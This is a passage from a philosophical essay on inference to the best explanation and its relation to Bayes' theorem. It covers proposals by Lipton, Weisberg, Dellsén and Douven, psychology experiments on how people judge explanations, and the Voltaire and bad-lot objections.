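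Pettigrew gives the example of an evening when he and his friend Robert walked past an empty bathroom to the kitchen. They saw one shadow pass towards the bathroom and come back, and then a second shadow come back too. Pettigrew concluded that they had failed to notice Robert's mother going in, while Robert concluded that it was a ghost. Robert may have given ghosts a higher prior than Pettigrew did. Or they may have agreed that ghosts are improbable but disagreed about the likelihood, because Robert thought a ghost would show itself in just this way. In either case, each could infer what seemed to him the best explanation without violating Bayes' theorem.

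Sometimes explanatory considerations can affect only the priors or only the likelihoods. If two hypotheses both entail the evidence, both likelihoods are 1, so any difference between their posteriors must come from the priors. Someone who wants to reject the idea that a powerful deceiver is producing all her experiences is in this position. In the urn case, the difference must come from the likelihoods, because a violet ball should favour one hypothesis and a green ball the other, and no choice of priors could favour both.

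It is less clear that explanatory judgements determine the probabilities. Salmon discussed two people who pick wild mushrooms, eat them and fall ill a few hours later. We infer that the mushrooms were poisonous. Salmon thought that we call this the best explanation because we already consider it the most probable, and not the other way round. Gijsbers adds a rival hypothesis, that CIA agents poisoned the wine the two people drank with the meal. If this were true, it would explain the illness just as well, but nobody would infer it. Lipton could say that it fits badly with explanations we have already accepted, such as those of what spies do. But as with Barnes's story of Harry and the dog, our knowledge of how often such things happen seems to be enough reason not to infer it.

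The recipe also can't be to give lovelier hypotheses higher priors in every case. Walker's detailed explanation of the sirens was lovelier than the vague one, but it entailed the vague one, so it couldn't have a higher prior. At best, the recipe applies to hypotheses that exclude each other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different difficulty. Suppose your neighbour, for no reason at all, already gives higher priors than you do to whatever you consider the best explanation. On the usual Bayesian view he is entitled to do this as long as his probabilities are consistent. If he wants to take Lipton's advice, should he lower his priors to match yours, or raise them further? The advice doesn't settle this, because Lipton never said how much confidence a given degree of loveliness deserves.

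### Weisberg: the right priors

Jonathan Weisberg (2009) tried to answer that kind of question by denying that all consistent priors are equally good. If they were, someone who began with a strong preference for bad explanations could keep inferring them without making a mistake. Weisberg therefore combined IBE with objective Bayesianism, on which priors must satisfy principles beyond consistency.

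The best known is the principle of indifference, according to which we should treat alternatives as equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. Its weakness is that we can usually divide up the alternatives in several ways. If all we know about an urn is that it holds three balls, each violet or green, we could treat the four possible numbers of violet balls (0, 1, 2 or 3) as equally probable, which makes the chance that all are violet 1/4. We could also treat the eight possible colourings of the individual balls as equally probable, which makes it 1/8.

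The choice affects what you can learn. Suppose you draw two balls, without putting them back, and both are violet. If you began with equal probabilities for the numbers, the probability that the last ball is also violet is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{4}\times 1}{\frac{1}{4}\times 1 + \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{3}} = \frac{3}{4},$$

since an urn with two violet balls yields both of them in two draws only a third of the time. If you began with equal probabilities for the colourings, the answer is 1/2, and the two violet balls have taught you nothing about the third.

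Weisberg proposed that explanatory considerations can favour some ways of dividing the alternatives over others. If several remain, we average over them, with weights that also depend on explanatory considerations. Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) contains a related proposal based on explanatory priority. The urn example shows why this is attractive. If someone filled the urn by tossing a coin for each ball, the colours of the individual balls explain the total, so it makes sense to start from the colourings. If she first chose a total at random and then picked balls to match, it makes sense to start from the totals.

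This gives explanation a real role in fixing probabilities, one that doesn't depend on anybody's taste. But the answer is clear only because we assumed something about how the urn was filled. For Mercury's orbit, nobody knows how to divide up the possible explanations, or how to weigh one division against another. Weisberg admits that his proposal doesn't go very far as it stands.

Leah Henderson (2014) argues that Bayesians don't have to add a preference for better explanations, because it follows from principles that objective Bayesians already accept. If she is right, IBE and Bayes' theorem agree, but van Fraassen was wrong to treat their agreement as an objection to IBE. A person who can't do the calculation can still use the explanation to estimate its result.

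### Dellsén: a working hypothesis

Dellsén argues in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation* (2018) that explanatory judgement can replace calculation in identifying the most probable of the available hypotheses, but usually not in determining how probable that hypothesis is.

In his example, a detective finds a woman dead from a gunshot wound. Her brother reported the death, and there is no suicide note. The detective thinks of three hypotheses: the brother shot her, she shot herself, or the brother hired an assassin. The brother's guilt explains the missing note better than suicide does, which suggests a higher likelihood. Most murderers know their victims and few are professionals, so the brother's guilt is also more plausible beforehand than a hired killing, which suggests a higher prior. If the hypotheses are otherwise about equal, the detective can rank the brother's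 guilt first without arithmetic.

She can't yet conclude that he probably did it. Suppose her judgements amount to odds of 10 to 2 to 1 for the brother, suicide and the assassin. If nothing else could have happened, the probability that the brother did it is 10/13, or 77 per cent. But if there is an 80 per cent chance that the truth is something she hasn't thought of, that probability falls to 15 per cent. The three explanations are ranked the same in both cases. Dellsén concludes that the main use of IBE is to pick a working hypothesis, the one to investigate first.

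On this view a bad lot does less damage, because investigating a false hypothesis can still turn up useful evidence. The detective also needs much less than Lipton asked for, since she only has to rank the hypotheses. Still, Dellsén's example makes the ranking easy, because the brother's guilt has a higher likelihood than one rival and a higher prior than the other, with everything else roughly equal. If one hypothesis had explained more and its rival had been more plausible beforehand, the detective would have needed some idea of how large each difference was.

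Many defenders also want IBE to justify belief. Darwin, for example, presented natural selection as a theory to accept, not just to investigate. In his later book, Dellsén allows that explanatory reasoning can justify fairly high confidence, but says that this takes much more evidence and a longer process, which may not succeed.

### Roche and Sober: does explaining add anything?

Even if explanatory thinking helps us arrive at probabilities, the fact that a hypothesis explains something might not be evidence for it. Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant* (2013), argue that it isn't. Let H be a hypothesis and O an observation, and let E be the claim that if H and O were true, H would explain O. They hold that

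$$P(H \mid O \,\&\, E) = P(H \mid O).$$

In other words, once you have taken the observation into account, learning that the hypothesis would explain it makes no difference.

The claim is most plausible when we know the relevant frequencies. Suppose complete records show that 30 per cent of a town's people smoke, but 80 per cent of those with a certain lung disease do. You learn that Ann, who lives there, has the disease, so the probability that she smokes rises from 30 to 80 per cent. Then a doctor tells you that smoking causes the disease, so Ann's smoking would explain her illness. The probability stays at 80 per cent, as it would have if the doctor had instead said that one gene causes both the disease and a craving for cigarettes.

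McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, reply that an explanation can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change when new evidence comes in. In their example, Tom and Sally both know that an urn contains 1,000 "x-spheres", some red and some blue. Sally also knows why there must be equal numbers of each colour. Both assign a probability of 1/2 to the next sphere being blue. Now suppose the first ten spheres drawn are all blue. If Tom began by treating every possible number of blue spheres as equally probable, his probability that the next will be blue is now 11/12. Sally's is 490/990, slightly under 1/2.

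Resilience clearly matters, but it is doubtful that Sally's comes from an explanation. If a reliable friend had told her that there were 500 of each colour, without saying why, her credence would have been just as resilient. It is resilient because she knows the numbers, and the explanation is one way of coming to know them.

Climenhaga, in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, challenges the claim in the case that seemed to support it best, where we have frequency data. He argues that even then, O makes H more probable only if there is an explanatory connection between them. Suppose the records cover only 20 patients in another town. If you learned that the link between smoking and the disease was pure coincidence there, you would have no reason to expect it to hold for Ann. This seems right, and it shows that the earlier example depended heavily on having complete records for Ann's own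 town. Scientists usually have only a sample, and they have to decide whether the pattern in it will continue. H doesn't have to explain O, though, because the gene could also provide the connection.

Cabrera (2018), in *Why It's Irrelevant Whether Explanatoriness Is Evidentially Irrelevant*, argues that even if Roche and Sober are right, IBE is compatible with Bayesianism. That also seems right. By Roche and Sober's equation, E adds nothing to P(H | O), but Dellsén's detective doesn't know P(H | O) and is using the explanation to estimate it.

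### Schupbach and Sprenger's measure

If explanatory thinking helps us estimate probabilities, perhaps we could also define how well a hypothesis explains something in terms of probability. Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger proposed a definition in 2011. The explanatory power of a hypothesis h with respect to evidence e is

$$\frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h \mid \neg e)}{P(h \mid e) + P(h \mid \neg e)}.$$

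The measure runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 if h makes no difference to how probable e is, and 1 if h makes e certain.

We can try it on the mushrooms, with invented numbers. Let e be the illness, and suppose that its probability beforehand was 0.36. The hypothesis that the mushrooms were poisonous has a prior of 0.30, and would make illness 0.6 probable. The hypothesis that someone had poisoned the wine has a prior of 0.01, and would make illness 0.9 probable. For the mushrooms,

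$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{0.6\times 0.30}{0.36} = 0.50, \qquad P(h \mid \neg e) = \frac{0.4\times 0.30}{0.64} = 0.1875,$$

so their explanatory power is 0.3125/0.6875, or about 0.45. The same calculation for the wine gives the following results.

| | Prior | Likelihood | Explanatory power | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Poisoned wine | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.025 |

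The wine hypothesis has almost twice the explanatory power of the mushroom hypothesis, but ends up only one-twentieth as probable. Someone who inferred whichever hypothesis scored highest on this measure would believe the wine was poisoned.

This happens because the prior cancels out. If we write x for the likelihood P(e | h) and p for P(e), the measure simplifies to

$$\frac{x - p}{x + p - 2xp}.$$

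When we compare explanations of the same evidence, the probability of the evidence, p, is the same for all of them, so the explanation with the highest likelihood always ranks first. The ranking therefore gives a Bayesian no new information, and to get from it to a belief she also has to use the explanations' prior probabilities.

The measure also leaves out most of what Lipton meant by loveliness. "Opium has a dormitive power" makes it certain that opium puts people to sleep, so it gets a perfect score. Mechanism, unification and simplicity affect the score only if they change the probabilities. The score doesn't show whether h explains e at all. A falling barometer makes a storm much more probable, and so scores well, but it doesn't explain the storm. We have to decide which hypotheses are explanations before we use the formula.

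*Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors* (De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes, 2025) lists eight formulas that people have used to measure the quality of an explanation, including the likelihood and the posterior. As with simplicity, there are exact measures but no agreement on which to use.

### Douven's bonus

Douven chose the other side of van Fraassen's dilemma. His rule starts like Bayes' theorem, by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood. It then adds a fixed bonus c to the result for the best explanation, and finally rescales all the results so that they add up to 1:

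$$P_{\text{new}}(H_i) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i) + f_i}{\sum_j \big(P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j) + f_j\big)}.$$

Here f is c for the best explanation and 0 for the others. If several hypotheses tie for best, they share the bonus.

Suppose that two hypotheses have equal priors and likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4. Bayes' theorem gives the first of them 0.3/0.5 = 0.60. With a bonus of 0.1, Douven's rule gives it

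$$\frac{0.3 + 0.1}{0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1} \approx 0.67.$$

Douven's rule is as much an algorithm as Bayes' theorem is, provided that someone supplies the bonus c and says which explanation is best. De Pretis and colleagues object that Douven gives no general way to choose c, and that only the best explanation gets a bonus, even if the second best is nearly as good.

The formula also has the odd consequence that irrelevant evidence can change the result. Suppose we add to the evidence that someone rolled a 7 on a ten-sided die, which has nothing to do with either hypothesis. Both likelihoods fall to a tenth of what they were, 0.06 and 0.04. Bayes' theorem still gives 0.60, but Douven's rule now gives 0.13/0.15, or about 0.87. A defender could exclude irrelevant evidence, but we can also describe relevant evidence in more or less detail. Adding detail makes the evidence less probable on every hypothesis,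 so a fixed bonus counts for more.

### Finding the truth faster

Douven admits that his rule is open to a Dutch book, but thinks it has advantages that make up for this. He tested it with computer simulations, which he published in 2013 and in his book *The Art of Abduction* (2022). In Pettigrew's version of the set-up, an urn holds ten balls, each violet or green, so there are eleven hypotheses about how many are violet. The computer starts by giving all eleven equal probability. It draws a ball, notes the colour, puts the ball back, and updates two sets of probabilities, one by Bayes' theorem and the other by Douven's rule. It does this 500 times, and repeats the whole sequence 1,000 times for each possible urn. The best explanation is the hypothesis that makes the draws so far most probable.

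Douven asked when each method first gave the true hypothesis a probability above 0.9. For every urn, the draw at which this most often happened was earlier with the bonus. The same was true when he counted only cases in which the probability then stayed above 0.9. He suggests that a researcher testing a medical treatment would want to be ready to publish before her Bayesian rivals.

Pettigrew answers with a deliberately silly rule. The rule is to do nothing until you have seen ten draws, then become certain that the urn has exactly as many violet balls as you have just seen, and never change your mind. If this rule ever reaches the right answer, it does so at the tenth draw, so it beats both Bayes' theorem and Douven's rule on Douven's test. But if half the balls are violet, ten draws contain exactly five violet ones only about a quarter of the time. The rule would leave you certain of a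 falsehood the other three quarters of the time, so speed is a poor measure of a rule unless we also count its mistakes.

Douven's other comparison does take mistakes into account. He ran sequences of 1,000 draws and compared the two methods at five points using the Brier score, which penalises each probability by the square of its distance from the truth (1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one). At every point and for every urn, the method with the bonus was more likely to be the more accurate of the two. But Douven notes that it was usually only slightly more accurate, and that when the other method did better, it did so by a large margin.

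The three-ball urn shows how this can happen. After one draw, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that the colour you drew is the majority colour, and the rule with a bonus of 1/6 gives it 3/4. The penalties for that hypothesis are as follows.

| You draw | How often | Bayes | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority colour | 2/3 | 0.111 | 0.063 |
| The minority colour | 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.563 |
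| Average | | 0.222 | 0.229 |

The bonus does better two times out of three but worse on average.

Douven thinks it is reasonable to care about being more accurate most of the time. Pettigrew compares this with taking a drug that is equally likely to help you slightly, help you a bit more, or do you terrible harm. You shouldn't take it, even though it would probably help. He also cites a 1976 theorem by Peter Brown, which shows that if you are going to act on your new probabilities, you should expect, judging by your present ones, to do best by following Bayes' theorem. If your present probabilities are badly wrong, another rule might serve you better. But you would need some reason to think so, and you could use that reason to correct your probabilities.

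Pettigrew has another result for people who reject expected values as a guide to choice. For any prior combined with a non-Bayesian rule, there is a different prior that, combined with Bayes' theorem, would have greater total accuracy however things turned out. This is a better argument than the Dutch book argument because it doesn't depend on anyone offering you strange bets.

In 2017 Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers extended the simulations to groups. Each member drew balls from her own urn, revised her probabilities, and then averaged them with those of members whose opinions were close to hers. All the urns held the same mixture. For most mixtures, some version of the rule with a bonus led to more accurate opinions than Bayes' theorem did. Pettigrew objects that a Bayesian wouldn't take averages. If you and a friend each draw a violet ball from identical three-ball urns, you both reach a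 probability of 2/3, and the average is still 2/3. But you can infer from your friend's opinion that she also drew a violet ball, so your probability should rise to 4/5. Averaging made the Bayesians too cautious, and the bonus may have helped simply by offsetting this.

De Pretis and colleagues moved the comparison from urns to a computer model of a financial market, in which traders follow different strategies. They tried to infer two of the model's settings from the prices it produced, giving all 289 possible pairs of settings equal priors. They replaced Douven's fixed bonus with rules that give every hypothesis some credit according to how well it explains the data. They made 20 comparisons, combining five true pairs, two versions of the model and two measures of success. One of the explanatory rules did best in 15, and Bayes' theorem in 3.

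The winning rule multiplies each hypothesis's likelihood by its posterior and then rescales. When the priors are equal, this amounts to squaring the likelihoods, as a Bayesian would if she counted the same evidence twice. With likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, the rule gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.36/0.52, or 0.69, instead of 0.60.

It would be surprising if counting the evidence twice were a good policy in general, and the design of the test may explain why it worked here. For each true pair of settings, De Pretis and colleagues used the most probable outcome under those settings as evidence. With the three-ball urn, this would mean always drawing the majority colour, and then the more confident rule always does better. Real evidence is sometimes misleading, and a rule that gives it more weight then does worse. De Pretis and colleagues warn against "sweeping claims" for either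 approach, and point out that they tested only one kind of model and no real data. The rules also differed only in the degree of confidence they produced. In every case they all gave the highest probability to the same pair of settings, which was the true pair in two cases out of ten.

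## What experiments show about how people judge explanations

Lipton's guiding claim is that people judge an explanation likely because they find it lovely. Psychologists can test this claim because it is about what people actually do, whereas Douven's simulations show what would happen to someone who followed his rule. The explanations that people find best are usually also the ones they have most reason to think probable, so the most useful experiments separate the two.

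### Stories that raise confidence

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported such a case in 1983. They asked one group how probable it was that the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. They asked a second group how probable it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although the second scenario can't happen unless the first does. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, suggests that the break seemed likelier because the invasion explained it. The mistake isn't confined to amateurs, since most of the people in the study were professional analysts at a forecasting conference.

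In the second edition of his book, Lipton took Tversky and Kahneman's work as evidence that people are bad at calculating with probabilities, and argued that explanatory thinking may help them do roughly what Bayes' theorem requires. The Polish example fits his description of how people reason, but it also shows them making a mistake. As with Walker's sirens, the extra detail made the hypothesis lovelier but could not have made it more probable, and people gave the lovelier hypothesis a higher probability.

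But the invasion may only have made the break easier to imagine. In "Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment" (1991), Derek Koehler surveyed many studies which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show that people who can think of an explanation for a possible event tend to overestimate its probability. In one of them, from 1977, students read a psychiatric patient's history and explained why he might later have killed himself. Even after learning that nobody knew what had become of him, they thought suicide more likely than other students did. Koehler concluded that merely imagining an outcome can have the same effect, as can any task in which people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true. If so, these studies give Lipton less support than he needs, because they don't show that better explanations raise confidence more than worse ones do.

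### One disease or two

Lombrozo tested one virtue, simplicity, which she measured by the number of causes. Students at an elite university read about an alien called Treda, who has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the first, and a Humel infection causes only the second. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96 per cent of the students chose Tritchet's syndrome. But having two diseases is usually less likely than having one, and many of the students gave that as their reason.

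Lombrozo therefore told 144 other students how common each disease was. In one version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, 268 had Morad's disease and 280 had a Humel infection. If Morad's disease and Humel infections are independent, the number of aliens with both is about

$$\frac{268 \times 280}{750} \approx 100,$$

so the two-disease explanation was twice as probable as the simple one. Yet 12 of the 18 students who read this version chose the simple one. In a further experiment, 108 students watched a series of aliens taking tests for each disease, instead of reading the totals. The table gives the share of students who chose the single disease.

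| Odds, one disease to two | Students who read the totals | Students who watched the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 89% | 59% |
| 2:3 | 61% | not tried |
| 1:2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo found that the students who read the totals behaved, as a group, like someone who starts out thinking one disease is about four times as probable as two, and then uses the numbers correctly. When two diseases were twice as probable, such a person would give the single disease odds of 4 to 2, or a probability of 67 per cent. The two-disease explanation therefore had to be about four times as probable before half the students would choose it.

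This figure describes the group and may not be true of any student in it. Each student made one choice and never stated how confident she was. For example, at odds of 1:10, seven of the 18 students chose the single disease, and those seven may have ignored the numbers while the other eleven used them perfectly.

The students who watched the tests also estimated afterwards how common each disease was. About 7 per cent of the aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms. At odds of 1:2, students who had chosen it as the explanation estimated 19 per cent on average, and the others estimated 8 per cent. At 1:10 the averages were 29 and 10 per cent. When one disease was the more probable explanation, or nearly so, the two groups' estimates didn't differ. Lombrozo infers that students first settled on the simple explanation and then misremembered how common its cause was. The students chose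 their own explanations, so the experiment can't rule out that some of them misremembered first. Still, this is some of the best evidence for Lipton's guiding claim, since preferring an explanation seems to have changed students' beliefs about how common a disease was.

In the last experiment, Lombrozo gave 24 students the missing number. At odds of 2:3, she told them that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases. Only 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent before. She asked another 24 students, without giving them the number, to choose the most *likely* explanation instead of the most satisfying one, and 46 per cent chose the single disease. People seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they don't know the probabilities, which is where Lipton thought explanatory considerations would help.

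People may prefer the simpler explanation because they assume diseases are rare, and so expect a patient to have one more often than two, rather than because they think simplicity makes an explanation better. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) describe this possibility, and Lombrozo grants that her results fit either account. Barnes's objection to Lipton therefore still stands, since people's general picture of how the world works could produce both their preference for an explanation and the probability they give it.

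### Ratings and probabilities in an urn experiment

Jonah Schupbach interviewed 26 people individually. He showed each person two urns of 40 balls. Urn A had 30 black balls and 10 white, and urn B had 15 black and 25 white. He tossed a coin to choose an urn, without revealing which, and drew ten balls from it one at a time. After each draw, the participant rated how well each hypothesis, urn A and urn B, explained the draws so far, and said how probable it was that the urn was A. Bayes' theorem gives the exact probability, which is 67 per cent after one black ball and 81 per cent after a second.

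Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *The role of explanatory considerations in updating*, used these data to test whether the ratings helped predict the probabilities people gave. The correct probabilities alone accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and adding the ratings raised this to 90 per cent. The model with the ratings also did far better on Akaike's criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

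So adding the ratings to the correct probabilities improved predictions of how confident people were. But each person gave the ratings and the probability within moments of each other. Someone who overestimated the chance of urn A for any reason, such as losing track of the draws, would probably also have rated it a better explanation. The experiment also leaves out most of what Lipton cared about, because neither urn hypothesis specifies more of a mechanism or unifies more than the other.

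Douven reanalysed the data in 2016 and found that participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to have more accurate probabilities by a standard scoring rule. This is surprising if explanation is just a source of bias, but the task may have favoured these participants. By the tenth draw, the balls drawn favour the right urn about 93 per cent of the time, so overconfidence usually improves a person's score and occasionally makes it much worse, as in Douven's simulations. With only 26 participants, the very bad scores may hardly have shown up.

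### Good enough, and better than the rival

Douven and Mirabile (2018), in *Best, Second-Best, and Good-Enough Explanations*, asked whether people follow something like Lipton's version of the inference, with its threshold. In one of their comparisons, as Mirabile and Lombrozo describe it in *Explanatory Considerations Guide Pursuit*, participants read about six realistic events, each with two possible explanations. One group rated how good the explanations were. A second group judged how probable they were and said whether they accepted the better one as true. The first group's average ratings were a better predictor of what the second group accepted than the second group's own probability judgements were.

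Different people gave the ratings and the verdicts, so no one's confidence could have influenced the ratings that predicted it, as it might have with the urns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the study is some evidence that, at least in some contexts, people infer the best explanation only if it is good enough.

Mirabile and Lombrozo gave slightly altered versions of the same stories to 72 adults. In one, a woman has been murdered, either by her jealous husband or by a coworker who wanted to stop her revealing incriminating evidence. Participants rated both explanations from 0 to 100 and said which they were more inclined to believe, if either. Each extra point for the better explanation raised the odds of believing it by 11.5 per cent, and each extra point for its rival lowered them by 7.3 per cent. Ten extra points for the better explanation would therefore nearly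 triple the odds, and ten for its rival would more than halve them. People seem to take the second-best explanation into account as well as the best, as they should according to philosophers who want the best hypothesis to be much better than the second best.

Belief rises smoothly in these figures, with no visible step at "good enough", but each person could still have a sharp threshold. If those thresholds differ from person to person, the group's acceptance will rise smoothly too. To find a threshold, an experimenter would have to test one person on many explanations of gradually increasing quality.

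Participants also said which explanation they would investigate first, and the ratings mattered less here than they did for belief. Mirabile and Lombrozo contrast belief with investigation partly because the philosopher Rune Nyrup has argued that IBE is better suited to justifying a choice of what to investigate than a belief. In this first study, the ratings were so closely correlated with probability that they no longer helped to predict what people would investigate once Mirabile and Lombrozo took account of probability. In a second study, with 135 adults, they described some simple explanations as improbable and some complicated ones as probable. This time the ratings still helped to predict what people would investigate, and the probabilities didn't.

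*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports three studies of what people do when new information conflicts with their beliefs. Participants tended to look for an explanation of the conflict and revise their beliefs to fit it. On this account, someone who is sure that Tim and Harry are enemies, and then hears that they went jogging together, would look for a reason why they might do so before deciding which belief to drop.

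### Is there a rule behind the ratings?

Douven and Schupbach also replaced people's ratings with scores calculated from the contents of the urns, using formulas such as Schupbach and Sprenger's measure of explanatory power. In *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism* (2015), they report that these scores improved on Bayes' theorem too, though less than the ratings had. In *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* (2020), Douven takes this as a sign that the participants were, at least implicitly and approximately, following a rule that rewards good explanations.

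The evidence that people follow a rule is weaker than that suggests. The scores are functions of the probabilities of drawing various balls, so they could improve the predictions whenever people depart from Bayes' theorem in a regular way. Someone who overreacted to every unusual draw might fit the scores just as well without thinking about explanation. People can also behave as if they followed a rule when they don't, as Kuhn said of scientists who learn from exemplars.

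Other results are evidence against the very simple rule that people give an explanation a fixed bonus for having fewer causes. Liquin and Lombrozo gave 544 adults a simple and a complex explanation. People strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two separate effects, as with Treda's symptoms. The preference was modest when they were explaining a single effect that two causes could produce only together. When either of the two causes could have produced the effect alone, people preferred the explanation that cited both. People also preferred two causal mechanisms to one in experiments by Zemla and colleagues based on explanations from Reddit, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*.

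A more complicated rule could allow for all this. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, propose a Bayesian framework that covers many of the values by which people judge explanations. But psychologists can always add inputs to a rule until it matches the choices people have made so far, and Williamson's warning about overfitting applies to them too. A convincing rule would have to predict new choices, preferably those of individuals.

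### Trained judges

If judging explanations is a skill that scientists acquire by training, experts should agree with each other more than novices do and be right more often. These experiments provide little evidence either way. Douven points out that the studies he reviews all concern laypeople and scientists might have responded differently.

Laypeople agree to some extent. In Douven and Mirabile's study, one group's ratings predicted what another group accepted, which would be unlikely unless the two shared some standards. Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, says that laypeople tend to value the same explanatory virtues as philosophers and scientists. If so, people don't get those values from scientific training, but they may still need it to apply them. For example, a layperson may share a chemist's preference for the theory that explains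 more reactions but lack the chemist's knowledge of which reactions it explains.

Disagreement among experts wouldn't show that they lacked the skill, because they might have different information. At odds of 2:3, Lombrozo's students split 11 to 7 in favour of the single disease. Among those who knew how many aliens had both of the other diseases, 20 out of 24 chose the two diseases. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about that number, not about how much simplicity should count. To test whether experts weigh the virtues differently, as Kuhn claimed, researchers would first have to give them all the same facts.

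Agreement wouldn't show that they had it either, since people can share a mistake, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did. Trout argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that both scientists and laypeople take a feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct, and that overconfidence and hindsight produce part of this feeling. Zemla and colleagues found that people's ratings of an explanation also depend on how expert its author seems. Scientists in one field might therefore agree because the same explanations feel right to all of them, or because they defer to the same authorities. A better test would compare people's judgements with answers that later become known, as when an autopsy confirms or refutes a diagnosis.

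Such a test would also be relevant to whether it is rational to rely on explanation, a question that agreement with Bayes' theorem can't settle alone. Douven cites a survey of 125 academics about screening for prostate cancer. It found no correlation between how closely their probabilities obeyed Bayesian principles and how accurate they were, and the most consistent person was also the least accurate. He argues that the best way to revise beliefs depends on the circumstances, including how much speed matters.

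People in Lombrozo's experiments made real errors by favouring simple explanations, but the experiments can't show how often this habit misleads people elsewhere. To test whether people follow simplicity or probability, she had to invent a planet where the simple explanation was often the improbable one. If simple explanations of symptoms are usually right on Earth, a doctor who favours them may do well.

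## Whether better explanations are more likely to be true, and whether one method is at work

A doctor can often check whether her explanation of a patient's symptoms was right. Checking whether lovelier theories of gravity or heredity tend to be true is much harder, because we usually judge those theories by how well they explain things. Lipton discussed two objections to the idea that loveliness is a guide to truth, which he named after Hungerford and Voltaire.

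### Hungerford and Voltaire

The Irish novelist Margaret Hungerford wrote that beauty is in the eye of the beholder. If loveliness also depends on the audience, the same explanation may be lovely to one person and not to another. But whether the explanation is true doesn't depend on the audience, so it is hard to see how its loveliness could be a guide to its truth.

Lipton replied that inference depends on the audience too. Two doctors should make different inferences if only one of them has seen a blood test, but nobody concludes from this that medicine is subjective. Loveliness also varies because people ask different questions, but answers to different questions needn't conflict. The peasant and the official gave different explanations of the famine in India, and both could be right.

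This deals with differences in evidence and interests. It doesn't help when two people have the same evidence, ask the same question, and prefer incompatible theories because one cares more about scope and the other about precision. At most one of the theories is true. Lipton accepted that standards of loveliness vary between scientific traditions, so he can't rule such cases out. He would have to say that some traditions have better standards than others, but he gives no way to tell which.

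Voltaire's objection would remain even if everyone agreed about loveliness. In his novel *Candide*, Dr Pangloss insists through a series of disasters that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Someone who infers the loveliest explanation seems to assume that we live in the loveliest possible world, and it is unclear why that should be true.

Lipton answered that this objection is really David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that we can't show, without arguing in a circle, that what we haven't observed resembles what we have. Every account of induction faces this problem, so it is not a special fault of IBE. The reply works against someone who doubts all induction. But a critic can accept everyday inductions, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow, and still ask why a theory that unifies more, or specifies a mechanism, should be more likely to be true. To answer her, a defender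 of IBE needs an argument about each explanatory virtue.

How well an explanation would help us understand something sometimes looks like a poor guide to whether it is true. Dellsén reports an example from the philosopher Katrina Elliott, who compares two explanations of why we can see very distant stars. One is that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so their light has had time to reach us. The other is that the universe is at most 10,000 years old and light used to travel much faster. If either were true, we would understand why the stars are visible, so the two seem equally lovely in Lipton's sense. Lipton could reply that the young universe is less lovely because it fits badly with our other beliefs. But then we may be choosing between the explanations using only those other beliefs, as Barnes argued about Harry and the dog.

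The prospects are better for scope. Suppose H₁ explains one fact, E₁, while H₂ explains both E₁ and a second fact, E₂. If the two hypotheses have equal priors and make E₁ equally probable, then

$$\frac{P(H_2\mid E_1\,\&\,E_2)}{P(H_1\mid E_1\,\&\,E_2)} = \frac{P(E_2\mid H_2\,\&\,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid H_1\,\&\,E_1)}.$$

Dellsén applies this to Darwin. Let E₁ be the fact that regions separated by oceans have different species, and E₂ the fact that a human hand and a bat's wing have similar bones. Natural selection explains both, since humans and bats inherited their bones from a common ancestor. The hypothesis that God made each species to suit its region explains only E₁. If the similar bones have, say, a probability of 0.6 on natural selection and 0.1 on the rival, natural selection ends up six times as probable. The variety of the evidence matters because, if E₂ had instead been the fact that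 another pair of regions had different species, we would have expected it on either hypothesis, and the ratio would have been close to 1.

Van Fraassen would reply that rationality requires only consistent probabilities, so no one has to choose 0.6 and 0.1. A creationist who thinks God reuses good designs might also give the similar bones a probability of 0.6 on creationism, and then the bones would not make natural selection more probable. So wide scope can be evidence of truth, but only given probabilities that come from beliefs about the subject. Voltaire's question then becomes where those beliefs come from.

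### The bad lot

Even if scientists always ranked a true explanation first when one was on their list, they could still be wrong every time, because the truth might never be on the list. This is van Fraassen's argument from the bad lot. In the nineteenth century, for example, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different theory of the mechanism of heredity, and all three were false. Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton proposed the chromosome theory only in the early twentieth century.

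In "Is the Best Good Enough?" (1993), Lipton replied that van Fraassen can't consistently grant that scientists rank theories reliably while doubting that they come up with true ones. Scientists use background theories to rank new ones. If most of these background theories were false, scientists would often rank a false theory above a true one, so reliable rankers must have background theories that are mostly true. But scientists chose those background theories from earlier lists of candidates, which must therefore have contained the truth fairly often. So scientists who rank reliably are also good at generating true theories.

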